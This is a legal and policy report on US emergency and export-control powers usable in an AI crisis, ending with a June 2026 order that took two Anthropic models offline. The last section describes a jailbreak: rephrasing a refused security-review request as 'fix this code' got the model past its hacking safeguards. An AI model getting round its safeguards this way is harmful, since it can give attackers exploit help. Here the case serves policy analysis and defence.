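# Emergency and expedited executive powers for responding to an AI crisis

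## How the US executive can act without a new law

Emergency and expedited executive powers are legal authorities that let a government act against a danger without waiting for the legislature to pass a law. In the United States, they are spread across statutes that Congress wrote for wars, embargoes, epidemics, power shortages and attacks on computer systems. AI is an unusually hard case for these powers because a laboratory's own tests or an attack already under way can reveal a dangerous capability in a single day, and no federal statute mentions shutting down an AI model. A President who wanted a model offline by the end of the week would have to find the authority in existing law.

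### Where presidential power comes from

A President can get legal power over private companies from a statute or from the Constitution, which has no general emergency clause. The U.S. Supreme Court considered how far a President can go without a statute in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, a strike threatened to stop American steel production. On 8 April 1952 President Truman issued Executive Order 10340, directing his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The steel companies sued. According to Justice Hugo Black's summary in the opinion of the Court, the government argued that the President had found the seizure necessary to avert a national catastrophe. The Court ruled against Truman 6–3, holding that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority. Black wrote that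 taking private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers".

Lawyers today rely less on Black's opinion than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which sorts presidential acts by what Congress has done about the subject. Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarizes its three categories. A President's power is greatest when he acts with authority from Congress. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, he acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result is hard to predict. His power is lowest when he acts against the express or implied will of Congress, and he then wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

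Jackson put Truman at the bottom of this scale. Congress had already provided a tool for such strikes in the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which it passed over Truman's veto. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains that Truman could have used the act to order the workers back for eighty days, but he seized the mills instead.

If a President ordered a company to switch off a model and cited only his constitutional authority, he would probably start in the twilight zone, because Congress has not legislated on the point. The company's lawyers would then argue that every statute giving him a narrower power over the same company or technology implies that Congress refused him the broader one. Taft–Hartley hurt Truman's case in this way. Relying on a statute is much safer, even if it is old and fits badly, and most of the legal argument about fast action on AI is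 about how broadly old statutes can be read.

### What an executive order can do alone

An executive order is a written presidential instruction to federal agencies. It binds private parties only where a statute or the Constitution gives the President that power. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), for example, lets the President regulate transactions with a foreign link after declaring a national emergency. Many orders don't rely on such a statute and instead tell an agency to write a rule, set up a process or submit a report. These orders place no obligations on companies until the agency acts.

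The agency may also be slow to carry out an order. *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026) tracks a set of orders on electricity supply that President Trump signed in 2025. One of them, dated 8 April, directed the Secretary of Energy to develop a process for identifying power plants critical to the grid. The Department of Energy published a study of regions at risk in July, but by late January 2026, more than nine months after the order, it had still not published the process. In the meantime the Department had forced several plants to stay open, but under the Federal Power Act, which it can use without an executive order.

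### Ordinary rulemaking, step by step

If an agency is to bind a whole industry, it normally has to write a regulation, which has the force of law. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) prescribes the method, which lawyers call notice and comment. Guides by Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) and by the auditors of Congress, in GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), describe roughly this sequence:

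1. The agency finds a statute that authorizes the rule and drafts a text. If the rule is "significant", the agency also prepares a cost-benefit analysis and sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations. A rule counts as significant if it is likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million or if it raises novel legal or policy issues, among other triggers. The office can waive its review.
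2. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and states its legal authority and the substance of the rule.
3. The public sends in comments, usually over 30 to 90 days.
4. The agency considers the comments, changes the text where it sees reason to, and takes the final version back to the White House.
5. The agency publishes the final rule and sends a copy to Congress, which can reject it by joint resolution. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is a major rule, meaning roughly one with a large economic effect.

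A rule about frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, would surely raise novel policy issues and so count as significant. The usual minimum comment period and the 60-day delay would together take three months, not counting time for drafting, analysis, review or revision.

Rules issued through notice and comment take far longer, though scholars dispute how much longer. Many hold that courts, Presidents and Congress have added so many requirements to the procedure that it has "ossified". Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, tested this claim on every notice-and-comment rule the Interior Department issued from 1950 to 1990 and found mixed and fairly weak evidence of serious ossification. The Regulatory Review's *Scholars Laud Rulemaking's Efficiency* reports that the same two researchers found a median of twelve months. Cato Institute's *What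 Regulatory Ossification* used a different method and found nearly the same median, 401 days from a rule's first appearance on the government's agenda of planned rules to its final publication, not counting lawsuits.

But medians over all rules include many routine ones. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that economically significant rules took about two and a half years on average, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* puts the average at 4.4 years when the agency had first published an advance notice to collect ideas. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply to the Yackees, argues that delay is a serious problem by any plausible standard.

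Even by optimistic estimates, ordinary rulemaking takes a year, which is too slow for an AI crisis. But the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets an agency skip the proposal stage for "good cause" and issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered any comments.

### How a company can fight back in court

A company that objects to a measure can ask a federal court to annul it. A Supreme Court opinion quoted by Yackee and Yackee lists the main grounds for annulling an agency rule, which are that the rule is procedurally defective, arbitrary or capricious in substance, or manifestly contrary to the statute. An AI developer could therefore argue that the agency skipped public comment without good cause, that it ignored evidence or gave no sensible reasons, or that Congress never gave it power over AI models. The last argument is stronger when a measure has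 vast economic or political significance, because the Court's major questions doctrine then requires clear authorization from Congress.

A full lawsuit can outlast the crisis, so the company will usually ask at once for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends the measure while the case goes on. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the company must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. A developer whose main product was offline would have substantial arguments about harm. It would have more difficulty with the public interest, particularly if officials told the judge that the model could help someone attack a power grid. The outcome would then depend largely on the strength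 of the company's legal objection.

The Supreme Court decided the steel case 55 days after Truman's order, which is fast for a case that went through three levels of court but a long time for a company whose business has stopped. A district court granted a preliminary injunction against Sawyer, but the court of appeals stayed the injunction, or put it on hold, so the government could keep the mills for the time being. The Supreme Court heard argument on 12 and 13 May 1952 and ruled on 2 June.

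Until 2025, one judge could also block a federal policy for the entire country. After President Trump issued an order restricting birthright citizenship on 20 January 2025, several district courts barred the government from applying it to anyone, including people who had not sued. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) ended most such orders. The Court held, by six votes to three, that these universal injunctions likely exceed the authority Congress has given federal courts, and it limited them to what was necessary to give each plaintiff "complete relief". In an example from the Court, cited by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, an injunction that stops the government from applying the order to a pregnant plaintiff's child gives her complete relief, and extending it to other people's children would not make her relief any more complete.

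Weil's *Supreme Court Ends Universal Injunctions* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes two remaining routes to wider relief. Plaintiffs can bring a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position, or they can show that only a broad order would give them complete relief. Plaintiffs succeeded by both routes within weeks of the Supreme Court's decision. Chandler's *Trump v CASA* records that a New Hampshire court certified a nationwide class on 10 July 2025, and that an appeals court upheld a universal injunction for a group of states on 23 July. The Supreme Court left open whether a court may still annul an agency rule for everyone under the APA, which is a different remedy from an injunction.

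For AI, the effect of *CASA* would depend on how many companies a measure covers. If an order names one developer, an injunction for that developer frees it completely, and *CASA* makes no difference. But if an order covers every developer of frontier models, a company that stays out of the litigation could still be bound after a rival wins.

### The National Emergencies Act

Many of the stronger powers become available only after the President formally declares a national emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* calls these "standby" powers, to distinguish them from the powers a President always has. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring an emergency. According to Kranz, the President sends a proclamation to Congress, publishes it in the Federal Register, and specifies the statutes under which he or his officials will act.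 The Act does not define "emergency", require any particular findings, or provide for judicial review.

In 2019, Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund, which showed how loose the standard for declaring an emergency is. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, notes that unlawful crossings were then close to a 40-year low, and quotes Trump saying "I didn't need to do this."

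A national emergency declaration unlocks powers in other statutes, which often carry their own conditions. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, counts 137 statutory powers that may become available when the President declares a national emergency, and 13 more that require a declaration by Congress. Press reports tend to attribute all 150 to the President, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) did. Declaring an AI emergency would not by itself require a developer to do anything until the President or an agency used one of the unlocked powers against it.

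An emergency lapses after a year unless the President publishes a notice continuing it, which presidents routinely do. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. The oldest, over Iran, dates from November 1979, and President Trump renewed it in November 2025. A new President can just as easily end an emergency. President Biden declared one over the West Bank in February 2024 and renewed it on 14 January 2025, and Trump terminated it six days later.

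Congress can end a national emergency only by passing a resolution, which the President can veto. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by simple majority vote, as Axios' *Trump's United States of Emergency* (2025) recounts, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held legislative vetoes of this kind unconstitutional. Congress later voted to end the border-wall emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency stayed in place. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, with Biden's signature.

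### Speed, durability and contestability

Three properties determine how useful a fast power is in a crisis. Speed is the time from the decision to act until the measure legally binds someone. Durability is how long the measure stays in force before it expires, is repealed, is revoked by a later government or is blocked in court. Contestability is how easily an affected party can get a court to suspend or annul the measure, and on what grounds. One of the power-plant orders that Kranz describes, which has nothing to do with shutting down AI, is a convenient example for applying these properties.

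Consumers Energy had planned since 2021 to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, and the closing date was 31 May 2025. On 23 May, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to keep running under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which allows such orders in an emergency for up to 90 days at a time. The order bound the operator from the day it was issued. It came 45 days after the President's order of 8 April, which told the Department to look for plants worth keeping.

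The order expired on 21 August, but the Department issued a second order on 20 August and a third in November, which together kept the plant open until 17 February 2026. The Department thus used a 90-day power for almost nine months, with no vote in Congress and no public comment. Complying with the first order alone cost a net $53 million.

Environmental groups, consumer advocates and states asked the Department to reconsider this and similar orders. It refused every request, and several of the challengers then went to the federal courts of appeals. Public interest groups filed their opening brief on 19 December 2025, four months after the first Campbell order expired. By late January 2026 the parties had not finished their written arguments in any of the cases, and the plant was still running.

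## Export-control letters and the Entity List: stopping chip sales at once

The Department of Energy's order to keep the Campbell plant open bound the operator the same day. The Commerce Department can move as fast against companies that sell AI chips abroad, and has done so several times since 2022. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country or reach foreign persons. BIS usually changes these regulations by publishing a rule. It can also send a single company what lawyers call an is-informed letter, which tells the company that specified transactions now need a licence. To restrict sales to particular foreign buyers, BIS uses the Entity List, a published list of parties to whom exports need a licence.

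### How an is-informed letter works

Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports according to who will use an item and for what purpose. Several of its sections let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) impose licence requirements by letter, and two of these matter most for AI chips. Section 744.21 (*Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*) lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item if it sees an "unacceptable risk" of military use in China, Russia or five other countries. Section 744.23 (*"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*) gives it a similar power over exports that might end up in a supercomputer or an advanced chip factory in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Both powers cover items that did not previously need a licence.

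Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, an official several ranks below the Secretary of Commerce, can give the notice or direct someone else to give it. The regulations don't require a hearing or a public finding first. BIS can give the notice orally but must then confirm it in writing within two working days. The company then needs a licence for any shipment the notice covers. Under section 744.21, BIS reviews applications for military uses in China with a presumption of denial, so in practice the letter is close to a ban.

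*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) discusses the letter that took two models of the AI developer Anthropic offline in June 2026. It points out that a letter imposes the licence requirement immediately and without notice and comment. A decision can therefore gain legal force in the time it takes to make a phone call.

The government does not make the letters public, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The public usually learns of a letter when a publicly traded company discloses it, because such companies must tell investors about events that materially affect their business, such as the loss of a market. A privately held company has no comparable duty, so a letter to one could stay secret unless the company or an official disclosed it.

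BIS has been sending is-informed letters more often. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) described them as a way for the agency to act ahead of its own efforts to regulate emerging technologies. BIS's newer rules on connected vehicles also allow such notices, and eCFR's *“Is-informed” notices* gives the agency the same choice between sending an individual notice and publishing one for larger groups. An agency writing export rules for AI models could include a similar clause.

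A letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS's authority covers exports and releases to foreign persons. BIS can therefore use a letter to stop an American company from shipping chips to Shanghai, but not to make a data centre in Virginia switch off chips it already has.

### The letters on Nvidia's chips

On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it needed a licence to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* quotes Nvidia's securities filing, which described the requirement as "effective immediately". ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reports that the stated reason was the risk of military end use, which matches the wording of section 744.21. Nvidia's competitor AMD also faced restrictions.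 McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, reported that Nvidia could lose up to $400 million in sales.

The letter also threatened business unrelated to Chinese buyers, because Nvidia did part of its H100 development in China and filled orders for other countries through Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) reports that by 1 September the government had allowed Nvidia to continue the development work and to use its Hong Kong facility for another year. Nvidia still needed a licence to sell the chips to Chinese customers. BIS could make this correction quickly, within six days, because it was dealing with one company. But a public comment period might have revealed these problems before the measure took effect.

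The letters restricted sales until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a general rule ready. On 7 October 2022, six weeks after the first letter, BIS released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), an interim final rule that applied to every exporter and covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment.

Nvidia meanwhile redesigned its products. The August letter had covered future chips that matched or exceeded the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which chips exchange data, and the October rule also used both criteria. A chip as fast as the A100 but with slower connections therefore remained legal. Nvidia introduced one within weeks, the A800, and later a similar version of the H100, the H800. Customers lost some efficiency when they linked many chips to train a large model, but they kept most of the computing power.

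The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the connection-speed criterion. BIS released the rule on 17 October 2023, to take effect on 17 November, which gave Chinese buyers a month to stock up on Nvidia's chips. On 23 October the government told Nvidia by letter that the new licence requirement applied immediately to its most powerful data-centre chips, including the A800 and H800. The letter changed only the date the requirement took effect, and only for Nvidia, whose shipments mattered most.

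Nvidia redesigned its chip for China again. The new chip, the H20, had much less computing power, which kept it under the new thresholds, but its fast memory made it useful for running trained models. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed this to investors the next day and estimated charges of up to $5.5 billion. It recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter, for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The charge was large because Nvidia had made the H20 for China, and few customers elsewhere wanted a weakened chip.

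Each redesign took months, so redesigns may not matter in a crisis lasting weeks. Over a few years they matter a great deal, since Chinese customers bought legal Nvidia chips for most of the period between August 2022 and April 2025.

### The letters on chip-design software

In May 2025 BIS also used letters to restrict sales of the specialized software that engineers use to design modern chips. Three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, dominate the market for it. Section 744.23 already required a licence when an exporter knew that a customer would use such software to design an advanced chip for production in China. The letters extended the requirement to sales to customers in China generally. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts for the year.

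On 2 July, less than six weeks after the first of these letters, BIS withdrew the requirement. The United States and China had meanwhile agreed a trade truce under which China would ease its export restrictions on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Nobody had shown that the risk of military use, if unacceptable in May, was acceptable by July. Letters suit this kind of bargaining because officials can withdraw them as easily as they send them.

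### How a company gets onto the Entity List

Unlike a letter, which restricts the seller that receives it, an Entity List entry restricts everyone who might sell to a particular buyer. BIS created the list in 1997 to stop nuclear proliferation and has broadened it since. The government can now list a foreign party if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

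The End-User Review Committee decides which parties to add to the Entity List. Its members are the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and the Treasury where appropriate. *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the procedure. Any member can propose a name to the chair, who comes from Commerce, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to postpone. It can add a party by majority vote. A member that loses the vote can appeal to two higher interagency bodies in turn and finally to the President. After a final decision, BIS can publish the entry without further interagency review. If the committee prefers to warn an exporter privately, its chair drafts an is-informed letter instead.

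Once a party is listed, exporters need a licence for whatever the entry covers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows almost none of the usual licence exceptions. A listed party can ask the committee to remove it, but removal requires a unanimous vote. One department can therefore keep a company on the list even if all the others disagree, unless one of them escalates the dispute. The listed party cannot appeal the committee's decision within BIS.

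The best-known listing is Huawei's, the Chinese maker of telephones and network equipment. The Commerce Department announced it on 15 May 2019, and it took effect the next day for Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States. American suppliers had to stop shipments, and US rural telephone companies that used Huawei equipment had reason to worry about maintaining it. On 20 May BIS issued a temporary general licence, a permission open to any exporter, so that companies could keep existing networks and handsets working for 90 days. It renewed the licence repeatedly until August 2020.

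Both Huawei's listing and the August 2022 letter therefore took effect before the government had dealt with their side effects, and it relaxed each in less than a week. Restricting sales first and granting exemptions afterwards seems reasonable in an AI crisis, provided that the agency has staff who can grant them quickly. Huawei's listing outlasted both the temporary licence and the change of President in 2021.

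### The affiliates rule

For most of the Entity List's history, an entry covered the named company and its branches but not its legally distinct subsidiaries, so a listed company could set up a new firm and buy through it. BIS would then have to find the new firm and list it too.

On 29 September 2025 BIS replaced this approach with an ownership test. Under the rule, the restrictions on listed parties automatically extend to any foreign entity in which they own at least 50 percent (Federal Register, 2025). Stakes held by different listed parties are combined. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of a company that is restricted because one listed party owns 30 percent and another owns 20 percent. Exporters must find out who owns their customers, and BIS can penalize them for an unauthorized shipment even if they did not know about the ownership.

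BIS issued this as an interim final rule and put it into effect the day it went on public display, one day before it was published in the Federal Register. The rule changed the legal position of a very large number of foreign companies without naming them. BIS invited comments over the following month and gave companies a temporary licence for some transactions until 28 November.

The rule had been in force for six weeks when Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China in return suspended its own export restrictions on rare earths, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains. The two governments prolonged the truce when the year was almost over, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then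 moved the end date to 10 January 2027. As of late November 2026, exporters were preparing for the rule to return on that date, though another extension could come at equally short notice. The text remains in the regulations, and Crowell & Moring's lawyers think BIS could reinstate the rule without further notice.

### Why courts rarely intervene

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority, removes most of the usual grounds for challenging a regulation. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821(a), the APA's notice-and-comment requirements and its chapter on judicial review don't apply to functions exercised under the export-control part of the Act. BIS therefore doesn't need good cause to skip comment, and it cited this provision when it extended the suspension of the affiliates rule. A challenger also can't use the APA to argue that a letter or a listing is arbitrary, which is normally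 the best way to attack a thinly reasoned decision.

Two kinds of claim remain. One is constitutional, for example that the government took away a company's property without due process. An American exporter can raise it, but a foreign company with no presence in the United States may have no constitutional rights to invoke. The other, called an *ultra vires* claim, is that the agency acted outside its statute altogether. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the challenger must show that the agency went entirely beyond its delegated powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. Showing that the agency's reading of the law is debatable is not enough.

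*Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how such a case goes. BIS had listed Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, China, in July 2020 over allegations of forced labour. The company argued that Congress had not authorized listings for human rights abuses and asked for a preliminary injunction. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that it could hear a claim that BIS had exceeded its statute but found the claim unlikely to succeed, because the Act refers broadly to foreign policy interests. The listing stayed in force for the two years before the decision.

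Nvidia could have shown enormous harm in April 2025, but to get an injunction it would also have had to show that it was likely to win. That would have been difficult, because the regulation plainly allows letters and a court could not have weighed BIS's evidence of military risk under the APA. Exporters probably also have a commercial reason not to sue BIS, since they will need licences from it afterwards.

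A letter based on a more unusual legal theory would be easier to challenge. If BIS demanded a licence for something that isn't an export, the company could argue that the agency had exceeded its statutory authority, and the exemption would not bar that argument.

### Reversals and gaps

Because courts have played little part, these measures have tended to last as long as the administration wanted. The H20 restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

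In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, a considerably stronger chip, for a 25 percent fee. He argued that the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so keep American firms ahead, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applicants that met added security conditions. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports, citing congressional figures, that by 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved the export of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. Approval does not mean the chips were sold, and in November Nvidia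 said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

A letter can also outlast a public rule. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on worldwide access to AI chips, which seems to have left foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies free to buy advanced chips without a licence. BIS issued guidance against such sales on 31 May 2026. An Nvidia official quoted in Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) said the guidance changed nothing for the company, because Commerce had already required it by letter to get a licence, so it could not have shipped the chips anyway. But an industry source in the same report estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had shipped through the gap. This may be because a letter to Nvidia does not bind a server maker or distributor that has already bought Nvidia's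 chips.

BIS tightened the general rules again on 19 November 2026, when its rule on remote access to AI chips took effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of holding up stricter controls. Trump defended his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*, Trump said Lutnick had not wanted to worsen relations with China.

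## The June 2026 letter that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco. Until then, such letters had mainly been used to stop chip sales. This one concerned two models that customers used over the internet without ever receiving a copy. Within five hours of receiving the letter, Anthropic had switched both models off for all customers worldwide. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government's intervention had led a company to suspend general access to a model.

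### From release to shutdown

Anthropic initially withheld its strongest line of models from the public. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 American technology and finance companies so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. About 40 more software companies later joined this programme, called Project Glasswing. The model could find unknown flaws and combine several of them into an attack without human help. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) notes that it was the first model to complete both of the test ranges that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to measure hacking ability.

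On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Only a small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like help with hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release.

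*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected. But officials already had doubts about who was using Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, so the events of the following days may have triggered the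 order without being the main reason for it.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, provided that occasion. Its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and on Thursday 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he spoke to the same day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

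The two sides describe Friday differently. An official said the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which the caller did not describe. The call came more than four hours before the letter, though some reports treat the 90-minute deadline as a term of the export order. The call also does not seem to have been an oral is-informed notice, since such a notice can only require a licence and, on Anthropic's account, the caller demanded a takedown.

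The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., roughly a day after Jassy's call. It was a binding order that required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and it warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic complied, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### Why an order about foreign nationals became a shutdown for everyone

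The letter applied to foreign persons inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, but it did not forbid Americans to use the models. Under the EAR, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A German engineer in Seattle on a work visa is a foreign person, but would not be if she had a green card.

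An online service can usually tell which country a customer is connecting from, and Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out. But it could not tell the two engineers in Seattle apart. The company said that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. If it had blocked only foreign connections, any foreign student or visiting researcher in the United States who stayed logged in could have put it in violation of the order, so the only way to be certain of complying was to cut off everyone.

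The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein observed that a control of this kind could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A narrower order could have exempted these employees from the start, and Commerce exempted them from the Mythos restriction two weeks later. If a developer had already verified its customers' nationality, a similar letter might leave American users online. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells AI companies to evaluate whether they need such checks.

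### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government made its public case mainly through David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI czar. On Saturday 13 June, Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. As Tom's Hardware summarizes his account, the jailbreak defeated the guardrails that separate the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. When he refused, it "reluctantly" imposed the control. Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Digital Today reports that the administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings before concluding that the evidence was sufficient.

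Anthropic's account differs on nearly every point. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, the day before Sacks's post, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Thousands of hours of testing before the release had found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

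In its more detailed account of 30 June, Anthropic acknowledges that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable.

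The closest thing to an outside review came from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who has held two government cybersecurity advisory roles. She read Amazon's report, and Kahn recounts her description of the method. The researchers gave Fable code with known vulnerabilities and asked it to review the code for security issues, but it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it wrote patches, and the researchers manually turned its output into scripts that could test them. An attacker could use the same request to locate flaws, because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. But Moussouris considered this exactly what defenders need from AI. She thought nobody could meaningfully fix this vulnerability in Fable and any attempt would make the model less useful for defence.

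One limitation of her review is that Anthropic chose her and gave her the report. An open letter against the controls, signed by about 100 security professionals, supports her view that other models could do similar work. But its signatories accepted that Mythos-class models are "quite good at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits".

The available evidence therefore suggests that this jailbreak produced ordinary output, but that does not fully address the government's worry. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. If only the guardrails separate the public from such a model, a harmless bypass may be a sign that a harmful one is possible. Anthropic replies that it deliberately set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. If so, Amazon's researchers bypassed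 only the blocks on requests within that margin.

Settling the point would require a much harder attack on the safeguards than the one described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, experts in the department that issued the order considered the safeguards Fable had on the day it went offline to be strong. The claim would be more credible if CAISI made it directly.

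### The way back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but negotiations were at an impasse by Tuesday. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think no current model can have.

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original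 restriction, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the danger lay in who could use it.

On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services waited somewhat longer.

Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, much as Moussouris had predicted. Within days, some users complained that Fable had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

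The company also made several promises:

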